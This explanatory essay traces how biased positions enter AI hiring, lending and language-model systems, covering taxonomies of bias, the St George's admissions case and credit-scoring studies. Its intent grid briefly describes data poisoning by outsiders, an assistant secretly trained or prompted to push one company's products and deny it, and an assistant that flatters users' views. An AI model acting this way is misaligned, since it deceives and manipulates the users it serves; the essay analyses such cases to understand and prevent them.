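# How harmful positions get built into AI systems, by accident and on purpose

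## What does it mean for an AI system to hold a position?

Employers use AI systems to screen job applications, lenders use them to score borrowers, and language models (the systems behind chatbots) answer questions on which people disagree. Any of these systems can have a *position*, which is a stable tendency to favour or disfavour some people, outcomes or views. *Encoding* is the process by which a position enters a system, through data, objectives, rules, training or instructions. It is sometimes deliberate but often unintended.

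Suppose two companies use software to screen job applicants, and each rejects a 58-year-old. The first company's software is a model that learned from ten years of hiring records. Managers in those years seldom hired anyone over fifty, so the model gives low scores to applications that look like an older person's. At the second company, a programmer wrote a line of code that rejects every applicant over 55. The first system has an *unintended position*, one that nobody responsible for the system chose, and the second has a *deliberate position*, one that somebody chose to put in. Deleting a single line would fix the second system, but it is much less obvious what would fix the first.

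### How people build these systems

The first company's model is a classifier, the usual kind of predictive model in hiring and lending. The chapter *Classification* in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the standard account of such models. The developer starts with past examples. Each example has features X, the recorded facts about a person (experience, degrees, gaps in employment), and a label Y, the outcome to predict. The model is a function f that turns features into a guess, Ŷ = f(X). A training procedure searches for a function that does well on the examples, as measured by an objective. Typically, the developer assigns a loss ℓ(ŷ, y) to each combination of guess and true outcome, and the procedure tries to make the average loss, E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)], as small as possible.

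Many models first produce a score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the share of people with features x who turn out well. The software then applies a cut-off. Suppose the loss from wrongly accepting someone is a and the loss from wrongly rejecting someone is b. For a person with score r, the average loss is (1 − r)a from accepting them and rb from rejecting them, so the rule that minimizes loss accepts whenever r is above a/(a + b). If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is 1/2. If the employer thinks a bad hire is four times as bad as a missed good one, the cut-off rises to 4/5, and the software rejects an applicant with a 70% chance of doing well. The factor of four isn't in the records; somebody chose it or left a default in place.

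Developers also make less visible choices when they pick labels. No one can measure "good employee" directly, so the developer has to pick a stand-in. If an employer uses managers' review scores, the model learns to predict those scores, including the managers' prejudices. The first company used past hiring decisions, so its model could be highly accurate at predicting what the managers would have done and still turn away the 58-year-old.

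Training a language model takes more steps, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by a team that included over 100 independent experts, divides into stages. First, developers collect and filter a very large body of data. In *pre-training*, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next, and after each error the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In *post-training*, developers shape its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, often according to what human raters prefer.

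The company that builds a product on the model usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A sentence added there can change the product's behavior within hours, without changing the model's weights.

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) maps the stages of development to find where bias can arise. It lists pre-training, fine-tuning and prompt design for generative systems but not for traditional ones, and a position can enter at each of these extra stages. People can at least read a system prompt, but they can't read a position in the weights. The second company's programmer could point to the line that set the age limit, whereas nobody can point to a line that contains a position learned in training.

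### Terms from law and auditing

A *protected attribute* is a trait that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among those protected under US law, and age is protected in employment. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. The chapter's example is a visit to Pinterest, which at the time of writing was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history gives a good deal of information about a person's sex, though a single visit gives almost none.

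Suppose two groups of equal size differ by δ standard deviations on each of n independent, normally distributed features. The best guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(δ√n / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 0.2, a gap too small to notice on a chart, one feature gives 54% accuracy, a hundred give 84%, and four hundred give 98%. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but it still rises. This is why removing the protected attribute from the data has so little effect. If a model relied on age and the developer deletes the age column, training can produce much the same function from graduation years, old job titles and email providers.

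*Disparate treatment* is the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the second applicant has a plain case of it. *Disparate impact* is the term for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. The first applicant may have a claim of this kind, depending on whether the employer can justify using the model. The two terms correspond only loosely to "on purpose" and "by accident", because an employer can know that a neutral-looking score shuts out older people and keep it for that reason.

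Outsiders can check a system in two broad ways. In a *black-box audit*, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in birth year. In a *white-box audit*, the examiner can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. A black-box audit would find an abrupt change in results between ages 55 and 56 at the second company, and probably a gradual one across ages at the first. The difference is a useful hint about whether the pattern was learned or programmed, but it isn't proof, because some learned models also produce abrupt changes and a careful programmer can write a gradual one. Neither kind of audit covers the staff's emails and design documents, which show what they knew and wanted.

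### Can an artefact hold a value?

Some people object to saying that software "favours" someone, on the grounds that only people can favour anything. Philosophers of technology have argued for decades about whether they are right, mostly using bridges, knives and guns as examples, and the answer affects how we can describe the two companies.

Ibo van de Poel, building on earlier work with Peter Kroes, argues that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and its proper use does so because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that harm because its makers did not design it for killing. A botched pacemaker does not embody the value its makers intended, because it does no good. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes the *intended* value, the *embodied* value, and the *realized* value, which results from actual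 use. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, applies the same distinction and reports a significant gap among the three.

The account must be extended for AI, because people rarely design an AI system as a whole. Van de Poel counts five kinds of component: technical artefacts, human agents, institutions (the rules people follow), artificial agents, and "technical norms" (the coded rules that govern artificial agents). The system embodies a value if the components people designed for it make it serve that value. Because such systems adapt, they can also drift away from a value their designers put in, which van de Poel calls disembodying the value.

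A recommender system that steadily pushes users into echo chambers, although nobody wanted it to, is a difficult case. Van de Poel argues that such a system fails to embody truth and respect, rather than embodying untruth or disrespect. But he adds that once the harm recurs, the designers have a duty to redesign the system and can no longer excuse the harm as unintended. This point matters for a *tolerated position*, one that began unintentionally but that someone responsible kept after learning of it.

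Michael Klenk finds the reliance on intention unworkable because intentions leave no reliable trace in the object. A manufacturer can copy a prototype exactly while wanting something different from it, and then two indistinguishable objects would embody different values. This could really happen with software. A third company's owner who dislikes older workers could hear about the first company's model and buy a copy for that reason. The two copies would have identical weights, so no inspection of the model could distinguish the accidental case from the intentional one.

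Klenk proposes to look instead at *affordances*, the actions that an object makes more likely for people in given circumstances. Tollon, who develops the same idea, points out that values can then become embodied "despite the best of intentions". This approach lets us identify an object's values without knowing what its designers intended. But it also makes the first and third companies look alike, and most people would want to distinguish them.

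Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the idea that values are embedded in things. They argue that if "AI" means code, it cannot contain values, since a value is a social idea whose meaning shifts and a program is a string of symbols. If "AI" also includes the people and institutions around the code, values are involved, but nobody inserted them as a component, because technology and society shape each other.

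Johnson and Verdicchio's best example is an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who placed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers bid more to reach young women, and the auction gave those slots to the higher bidders. The bias came from the auction code and the advertisers' bids together. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that engineers who look only at the code will propose only improvements to the code.

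This seems right for the advertisement, and it is a good warning to anyone who audits a model in isolation. It applies less well to the age limit, because deleting that line would let the 58-year-old through without any change in society. "Embedding" is a metaphor, but in that case it is useful for finding what to fix.

Joseph Pitt goes furthest in defending the view that technology is neutral. The philosopher Heyndels remarks that explicit defences of this view are hard to find and names Pitt as a clear exception. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and only decision-makers have values. He discusses the famous but disputed story that the planner Robert Moses ordered low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, from reaching the beaches. Pitt asks to be shown the racism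 in the blueprint. He argues that the drawing contains heights and depths, and that nothing in it marks one number as a value and another as mere engineering.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that Pitt's definition nearly settles the question in advance. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether a mind has to be involved. On his test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The age limit would easily pass, because nothing else seems to justify it. A learned penalty for gaps in employment might not, since gaps could predict both performance and age. Someone who wanted to hide a preference would therefore try to supply a second justification of this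 kind.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, accept Pitt's link between values and decisions but use it to argue against him. Unlike a bridge, an artificial agent, meaning a system that acts in some environment to reach a goal, makes choices by ranking its options and taking the top one. They draw on tests by Pan and colleagues in 134 text-adventure games, with labels for behaviour such as lying, killing and stealing. An agent with an add-on model that marked down immoral actions behaved better than the plain version in ten of thirteen categories, but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. A GPT-4 agent prompted to act morally improved in every category except deception, where it was marginally worse.

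So a designer can change what a system ranks first, even with a few sentences of instruction, and the method doesn't require those instructions to be good. It is less clear whether this refutes Pitt, because he asked for someone who *endorses* the ranking. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson holds that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot truly make moral choices. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a middle position, granting current systems "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

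The choice of theory has odd results for the two applicants. If embodied values require intention, the age limit embodies a disvalue, while the first company's model only has a bad side effect. Swoboda and Lauwaert might not agree even about the age limit. They deny that a cash machine holds the value of honesty, because it only carries out instructions and has no internal model of morality. A rule that drops everyone over 55 is no more sophisticated, so by that standard it would not embody a disvalue either, even though it is the clearest case of deliberate exclusion.

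The word "position" applies to both companies because it requires only a stable tendency in what the system does, which an examiner can measure. Establishing who intended that tendency takes separate evidence. At the company that bought the copied model, that evidence would be the owner's letters.

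## How can positions be sorted by where they enter and who meant them?

An engineer who found the penalty for older applicants in the copied model's weights still wouldn't know who, if anyone, intended it. Where a position entered and who meant it are separate questions, and researchers who classify bias in computer systems have mostly studied where it enters.

### The main classifications

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early and much-cited classification, *Bias in Computer Systems*, in 1996. They called a system biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. This definition excludes a fault that loses one application at random, because the fault isn't systematic. It also excludes a lender that consistently turns down people with a record of unpaid debts, because that isn't unfair.

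"Bias in Computer Systems" sorts biases by origin. *Preexisting* bias comes from attitudes and institutions that predate the software. One example is a program that automated decisions under the British Nationality Act 1981. The Act treated a man as the father of only his legitimate children and a woman as the mother of all of hers, and the program applied that rule. *Technical* bias comes from the limits of the technology. A booking system that fits only a few flights on each screen puts the flights on the second screen at a disadvantage. *Emergent* bias appears in use, when the users or the society around them differ from what the designers assumed. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions works poorly in a district where many people can't read.

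This scheme helps engineers see where to look for bias. But it groups accidental biases with intended ones, as Friedman and Nissenbaum recognised. A preexisting bias can enter because a programmer absorbed it without noticing, or because a client asked for it. The emergent category also depends on a clear point when design ends and use begins. Chatbots may not have one, because a developer may retrain the model after release and an operator can rewrite its system prompt at any time.

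*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) instead follows the steps of building a predictive model. The developer first picks the label to predict, which the paper calls the *target variable*. An employer who predicts how long applicants will stay rejects different people from one who predicts their sales. If women have tended to leave sooner because managers treated them badly, a model that predicts length of stay rates new female applicants lower because of that treatment.

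The next place a harmful position can enter is the training data, where recorded outcomes may reflect earlier prejudice or the records may miss some people altogether. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* discusses Kate Crawford's warning about "dark zones or shadows" in large data sets. A well-known example is Street Bump, a Boston app that used drivers' phones to detect potholes and so risked overlooking neighbourhoods where fewer people had smartphones.

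The developer also selects features, and coarse features hide relevant differences between people. If the only evidence of ability is the name of a university, a gifted applicant who couldn't afford to go there looks the same as everyone else who didn't go.

Even accurate and detailed features can be proxies. Under the narrow definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it produces a disparate impact. Suppose an insurer may not ask about a genetic condition, and its model predicts that members of a certain online patients' group will be expensive to cover. Membership is useful to the insurer because it picks out people with the condition. The insurer may never learn this and may know only that the model saves money.

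Barocas and Selbst end with *masking*, in which someone discriminates deliberately and makes the result look like the by-product of a neutral model. A lender who wants to keep out a minority can collect a skewed sample, insist that prejudiced past decisions are a fair standard, or choose features too coarse to separate good borrowers from bad. Each of these can also happen by accident, so masking fits awkwardly in a list of entry points. It describes an intent that can accompany any of the others.

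Barocas and Selbst judge that discrimination through data mining is "almost always" unintentional. That is plausible, since a model can inherit prejudice without anyone trying, while masking (disguising deliberate discrimination as accidental) takes some skill and a motive. But no one can confirm it by counting known cases, because successfully masked discrimination would be counted as accidental.

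One large database records whether risks are intentional. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe MIT's collection of 1,725 risks, extracted from 74 published frameworks. They could code 1,480 of these by cause, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For most of the rest, the original framework left the intent unclear. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, reported nearly the same proportions, 34% and 35%, for an earlier edition with 1,612 risks.

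The even split is compatible with "almost always" because the two claims are about different things. The repository covers cyberattacks, fraud and weapons as well as discrimination, and it counts the categories of risk that people have written about, whether or not they have happened. In the earlier edition, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation made up only 6% of the risks, although 63% of the documents mentioned them. The team didn't record how likely or severe any risk was, and it hasn't yet tested whether outside coders would sort the risks the same way. The 35% therefore shows that writers on AI risk take intention seriously, but it doesn't measure how many of the biased hiring tools on the market are biased on purpose.

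The repository also sorts risks by timing, with 13% before deployment and 62% after. These categories are a poor guide to where positions enter, because a lender's model may learn a prejudice months before it harms a borrower.

### A grid of entry points and states of mind

It is more useful to ask separately where a position enters and who meant it, so the table below sorts positions by both. The rows follow the order in which people build and use a system, with labels and objective in one row because together they define what counts as a good answer. The columns give the state of mind of whoever is responsible. Most of the examples are invented.

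| Where it enters | Unintended | Tolerated | Deliberate and open | Deliberate and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A city maps potholes from phone reports and misses poorer streets | The city learns of the gap and keeps using the map | A developer announces that it removed extremist forums from its training text | An outsider plants slanted documents where a developer will collect them |
| Labels and objective | A hiring model learns to copy managers who seldom hired older people | The employer sees the age gap and keeps the model because it saves time | A university announces that its score rewards progress made at a weak school | A lender defines "bad loan" in the way that shuts out one district |
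| Features and rules | A form cuts off long surnames, and the software rejects those applicants as unverified | Staff log complaints for years and nobody changes the form | A program applies a statute's separate rule for unmarried fathers | A programmer adds an undisclosed age limit |
| Post-training | Raters reward agreeable answers, and the assistant comes to favour whatever view the user holds | The developer measures the flattery and keeps it because users come back | A developer publishes the principles that it trains its assistant to follow | A developer trains an assistant to promote one company's interests and tells nobody |
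| System prompt | An instruction to reward "polished English" lowers the marks of second-language writers | The recruiter notices and leaves the instruction in | A shop's assistant tells customers that it recommends only the shop's own brands | The assistant has orders to push those brands and deny it |
| Use after release | A job advertisement reaches fewer women because other advertisers outbid the employer for them | The employer sees the figures and renews the campaign | A clinic announces that it will use a risk score to put older patients first | A manager runs a strict screening tool only on applicants from one district |

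Some of these positions are harmless or even welcome, and people will disagree about which. Being open about a position isn't enough to show that it's harmless, since a government can publish a rule that chatbots must follow its official line.

Engineers have to repair something different in each row of the table, but a case can move from one column to another without any change in the software. For example, the city's map stays the same when the city learns of the gap.

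"Open" has to describe the position rather than the rule, because a published rule can hide a position. For example, an employer may advertise that a job requires ten years of unbroken service without disclosing that it chose the requirement to exclude mothers. That position belongs in the hidden column, even though everyone can read the rule.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to screen applicants. The program moved from one category to another without any change to its code. The *BMJ* described the case in a 1988 editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*.

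A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how staff handled applications. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants by race. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

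In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of them. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, they would have received about 42 offers a year from a school with 150 places.

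St George's nevertheless had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster. Anyone who looked only at the student lists would have investigated the Westminster first. That comparison is shaky, though, because nobody knew what share of each school's applicants came from minorities. The commission could at least examine the program at St George's, which nobody can do with a selector's private judgement.

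The St George's case fits most obviously in the row for labels and objective. Franglen treated the panel's gradings as the right answers and tuned the program to match them, much as a training procedure would today. Barocas and Selbst use the case to illustrate how prejudice in past decisions carries over into a model. The *BMJ* also held that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system.

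But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the form had no question about race. Someone had to write a step that derived a racial category from surname and birthplace, and that step belongs under features and rules. A modern model could learn the same pattern from raw surnames without anyone writing that step, so this kind of discrimination is easier to produce by accident now than it was in 1979.

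The column, which records intent, is harder to assign. Franglen's reported aims were to save labour and make selection consistent, so on that evidence the position was unintended at first. One could object that nobody deduces an applicant's race by accident. The best reply is that a programmer might include race because it improved the match with the panel, without thinking about the people it would exclude. That is a weak defence, but it is different from wanting fewer minority students.

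The commission's major criticism was that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. Once someone responsible understood the weights and let the program keep running, the position became a tolerated one. An auditor testing the program would have got identical results the day before this change and the day after.

When the position moved from unintended to tolerated depends on who counts as responsible. If only the head of the school does, it may have stayed unintended until Burke and Collier went to the commission. The commission set a wider standard, under which all staff who take part in selection have a responsibility to find out what a program contains. By that standard, the position became tolerated as soon as the first selector learned of it and kept quiet. The wider standard seems better, because otherwise an organisation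 could avoid responsibility by making sure that bad news never reached its head.

People who kept quiet had understandable reasons. Camden New Journal's *Roots of racism in a hallowed profession* reports that leading bodies in the profession ostracised Burke and Collier for some years, after the two had also published a paper on bias in recruitment to London's medical schools. A member of staff who noticed the weights risked nothing personally by staying silent. The commission went some way towards changing this by recommending that selectors be trained, that no one person control any stage of selection, and that the national form include a question about racial origin so that schools could monitor their results.

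### Intent comes in degrees

"Tolerated" is a single column, but people can know about a harm and accept it to very different extents. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law in the United States, grades states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose an employer's screening model rejects older applicants. The employer acts with purpose if that is the result it wants, and with knowledge if it doesn't care about age but is practically certain of the effect. It is reckless if it suspects a problem and runs the model anyway, and negligent if the problem never crossed its mind although a careful employer would have checked. (Proving which of these applies is a separate problem, and one for the courts.)

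Positions that someone intended go in the deliberate columns, and positions that someone only knew about go in the tolerated one. Negligence counts as unintended, since nobody chose the position or knew of it, but that classification can sound too forgiving. Lumley (2018), a statistician, wrote a mock dialogue that seems to be about a biased hiring tool at Amazon. One speaker, who turns out to be talking about St George's, argues that however the bias came in, the makers "should have been aware of the potential and audited the results". In 1979 a programmer could perhaps have said that nobody knew software might do this, but that excuse became steadily weaker after the *BMJ* published the case.

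The grid doesn't handle recklessness well. An employer that suspects a problem but refuses to run the test doesn't know the problem exists, so its model stays in the unintended column and the employer benefits from not looking. The most sensible fix is to treat a specific warning as knowledge. If a recruiter emails management that no one over fifty has passed the screen since March, the position then counts as intended, even if management never opens the email.

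People may also understand only part of what their system does. The insurer with the patients' group may know only that its model saves money. It may also know that the model turns away people with the genetic condition, or even that the savings come from turning them away. The more the insurer knows, the harder it is to call the result an accident, but no obvious line separates innocence from guilt.

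This is why sorting positions only into intentional and unintentional gives results that depend on the definition used. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it occurs as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Under that definition, if an employer uses a model to save time and expects it to shut out older people, the exclusion is intentional. Barocas and Selbst contrast unintentional discrimination with a conscious choice by the programmers, and by that test the same exclusion would probably be unintentional. Giving tolerated positions their own column avoids forcing such a case into either category.

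### Different people can mean different things

Another weakness of the grid is that it assumes a single state of mind behind each system, when most systems pass through several people or companies. In a hypothetical case, a data broker designs a "household stability" score to help landlords avoid single mothers, but doesn't disclose that purpose. A software developer buys the score in good faith and builds it into a tenant-screening tool. A property company that uses the tool notices that single mothers rarely pass, and keeps using it. One of its letting agents, who dislikes children, applies the tool strictly to family flats and waives it for studios.

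The broker's position is deliberate and hidden, the developer's is unintended, and the company's is tolerated. The agent has added a second hidden choice by how they use the tool. We can't usefully say whether the tool discriminates on purpose without saying whose purpose we mean. At St George's, too, some of the selectors whose choices Franglen copied may have meant to keep women out, whatever Franglen himself intended.

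Material planted by an outsider makes the definitions even harder to apply. The resulting position is both deliberate, because the outsider chose to put it in, and unintended, because nobody responsible for the system did. Recording a state of mind for each person or organisation involved resolves the conflict.

Douglas Yeung's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, published in Scientific American, was an early warning that hostile actors could secretly add bias to the data a system learns from. Public discussion had focused on unconscious bias. In one of Yeung's scenarios, a corporation releases biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it and make worse products. In others, hate groups use biased algorithms to exclude people, or a foreign government uses them to deepen public divisions.

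In Yeung's most troubling scenario, an attacker knowingly trains on a data set that is already biased, as many are. A forensic examination would find no altered records, and the attacker could claim to have made the same mistake as everyone else. As with the copied hiring model, two lenders could knowingly use the same flawed records for different reasons. If one wants to exclude minority applicants and the other just doesn't want to pay for better data, the first lender's position is deliberate and hidden, and the second's is tolerated.

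Yeung offered these as possibilities and did not document an attack. He also acknowledged that "motivation may be beside the point", since any bias is a flaw in systems that society relies on. That is mostly right for someone who has lost a loan or an interview, because the remedy is a fair decision whatever the motive. Motive matters more for prevention, because a supplier that made an honest mistake will probably correct its data when a customer complains, but one that planted the bias has a reason to try again and hide it better.

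## How do harmful positions get into credit decisions?

To automate its decisions, a lender trains a classifier on old loans, much as the first company did with its hiring records. The features include income, debts and missed payments, and the label is whether the borrower defaulted. The lender has to decide what counts as default, for instance falling 90 days behind within two years. Lenders often convert the model's estimated probability of default into a credit score, where a higher score means lower risk.

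As in hiring, the cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the lender earns $50 on a small loan if the borrower repays and loses $450 if the borrower defaults. Nine repaid loans then cover one default, so the lender approves only applicants whose risk of default is below 10%. Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, so a wrong estimate can cost people money even when they get the loan.

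A lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. If it used to wrongly reject a certain kind of applicant, its own records contain no loans that would reveal the error.

### A postcode that stands in for a group

Suppose 80% of group X live in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2, while the reverse is true for group Y. The recorded default rate is 5% in postcode 1 and 12% in postcode 2. A lender that has only this information, and rejects applicants from postcodes with a default rate above 10%, approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. It therefore approves 80% of group X and 20% of group Y, even though its software never receives anyone's group.

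A default rate depends on the loans as well as the borrowers. The lender could be right that 12% of borrowers in postcode 2 default, and that it would lose $10 on the average loan at that rate, even if people in both postcodes are equally reliable. Suppose that in both places, 5% of borrowers default on an ordinary loan and 15% on an expensive one, because higher payments leave less room for a lost job or a medical bill. If nobody in postcode 1 got an expensive loan, but brokers sold them to 70% of the borrowers in postcode 2, the recorded default rate in postcode 2 would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%. The whole gap between the postcodes would then come from the price of the loans.

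This lender turns down ordinary loans in postcode 2, although they would have earned it an average of $25 each. Because it makes no loans there, it never collects the records that would correct its estimate.

In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the US government after an investigation showed that the bank had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages, the costlier kind meant for riskier customers, while offering prime loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) notes that similar borrowers default more often on subprime loans than on prime ones. Lenders that later trained models on such loans could pick up the results of that deliberate steering without knowing about it.

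Credit reports can be lopsided too. According to the department, payday lenders don't usually report loans that customers pay off, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports. As a result, a payday loan can lower a borrower's score but usually won't raise it.

### Thin files and blind models

Some applicants have too little on file for a lender to judge them well. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to mortgage and property records and checked how well a widely used credit score predicted default. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers looked at how they handled other debts, such as car loans. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. It was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage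 applicants than for others.

An unreliable score hurts good borrowers because a sensible lender gives it less weight and relies more on the population average. Suppose an applicant's file suggests a 5% risk and the population average is 12%. If the file is detailed enough for the lender to give it three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 6.75% and the lender approves the loan. If the file is thin and gets only a quarter of the weight, the estimate is 10.25% and the lender rejects an applicant who may be just as reliable. The rejected applicant also loses a chance to build a fuller file.

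Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference in accuracy. Differences in credit files, such as fewer past loans or a shorter history, explained about half of that difference. In their simulation of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. That estimate depends on their assumptions about how lenders behave, but it suggests that better data would help more than a better algorithm.

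Useful new data can be hard to find. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, let some applicants with little credit history share their record of buying Apple devices. The bank dropped the programme after concluding that the records didn't make its decisions more accurate.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the machine-learning models. Such a model can change who benefits in two ways. It can capture more complicated relationships between the inputs and default, or it can infer an excluded trait such as race from the other inputs. The disparity came mainly from the first, so a lender that removed every proxy for race would still have most of this disparity.

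*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines data on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, including all the inputs to the platform's risk model. The platform set prices automatically and did not use race or gender. If it had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have earned roughly similar returns. Instead, it in effect overcharged women, whose loans returned 9.1% a year against 8.3% for men, and undercharged Black borrowers, whose loans returned 7.7% against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

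The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. This can happen with any model that leaves out a relevant trait. If women with a certain file default 4% of the time and men with the same file default 6% of the time, a gender-blind model trained on equal numbers of each will estimate a 5% risk for both.

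Adding race and gender to the model fixed the error, but a US lender that did this would break the law. The result is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models barely help, because a lender can correct the average for a group and still be unable to tell that group's good borrowers from its bad ones.

The study is also a warning against assuming that blind models always harm the groups that have suffered most from discrimination. On this platform the error favoured Black borrowers, at least among people who got loans. (The platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, so the measured gaps are approximate.)

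### Prices and approvals in the mortgage market

A lender can estimate risk correctly and still charge some people more than their risk justifies. This is hard to prove because outsiders rarely see everything the lender saw. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used the US mortgage guarantee system to avoid this problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default for a set fee. If two loans carry the same fee but different interest rates, default risk can't easily explain the difference.

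Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year in extra interest on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) combined. Online lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller ones on some FHA loans. Their 2019 draft had been more favourable to online lenders on approvals, finding that they did not discriminate. The draft linked the price gaps to strategic pricing, in which lenders charge more to people less likely to shop around. An algorithm that maximises profit could learn to do this without anyone mentioning race.

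Researchers with access to confidential mortgage applications have found less discrimination in approvals than an influential study did in the early 1990s. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After Bhutta and colleagues accounted for credit scores, debts and the recommendations of race-blind underwriting software, a gap of 2 percentage points remained for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The earlier study found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

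Even the remaining gap may overstate the role of discrimination. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, which suggests they were acting on risk factors missing from the data. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a separate study, documents unequal access for otherwise identical borrowers, even when they had the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

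Bhutta and colleagues measured whether lenders treat applicants with the same recorded risk differently. They acknowledge that they take the records as given. In the town with two postcodes, a study of this design would find no discrimination, because the lender treats applicants with the same recorded risk alike. Their study is good evidence that few mortgage lenders now reject people directly because of race, but the results can't show that the recorded risks are fair.

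### Language models as underwriters

Lenders seldom rely on a language model alone to judge credit risk, but they have begun to use language models in their work. A general-purpose model poses a different risk because it carries associations from its training text as well as from loan records.

In an early experiment, described in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap grew to about 13 points for applicants with low scores. The researchers also found disparities when they replaced the racial label with names or cities, and they saw similar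 patterns across eight models from three companies. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points.

Those models are now old, and the results of experiments from 2026 are more complicated. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) made 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. Google's open model Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate, and two other open models gave similar results.

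In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested how an applicant's neighbourhood affects credit decisions. They gave four small open models two versions of 8,373 real applications. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Three of the models denied applications significantly more often when they described the actual neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the matched white neighbourhoods.

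Tripathy and Buckmann had used the same Llama model to check their results on names. An auditor who varied only the names could have approved a model that penalised people for where they lived. Only the name experiment included credit scores, so its results aren't exactly comparable with those of the neighbourhood experiment.

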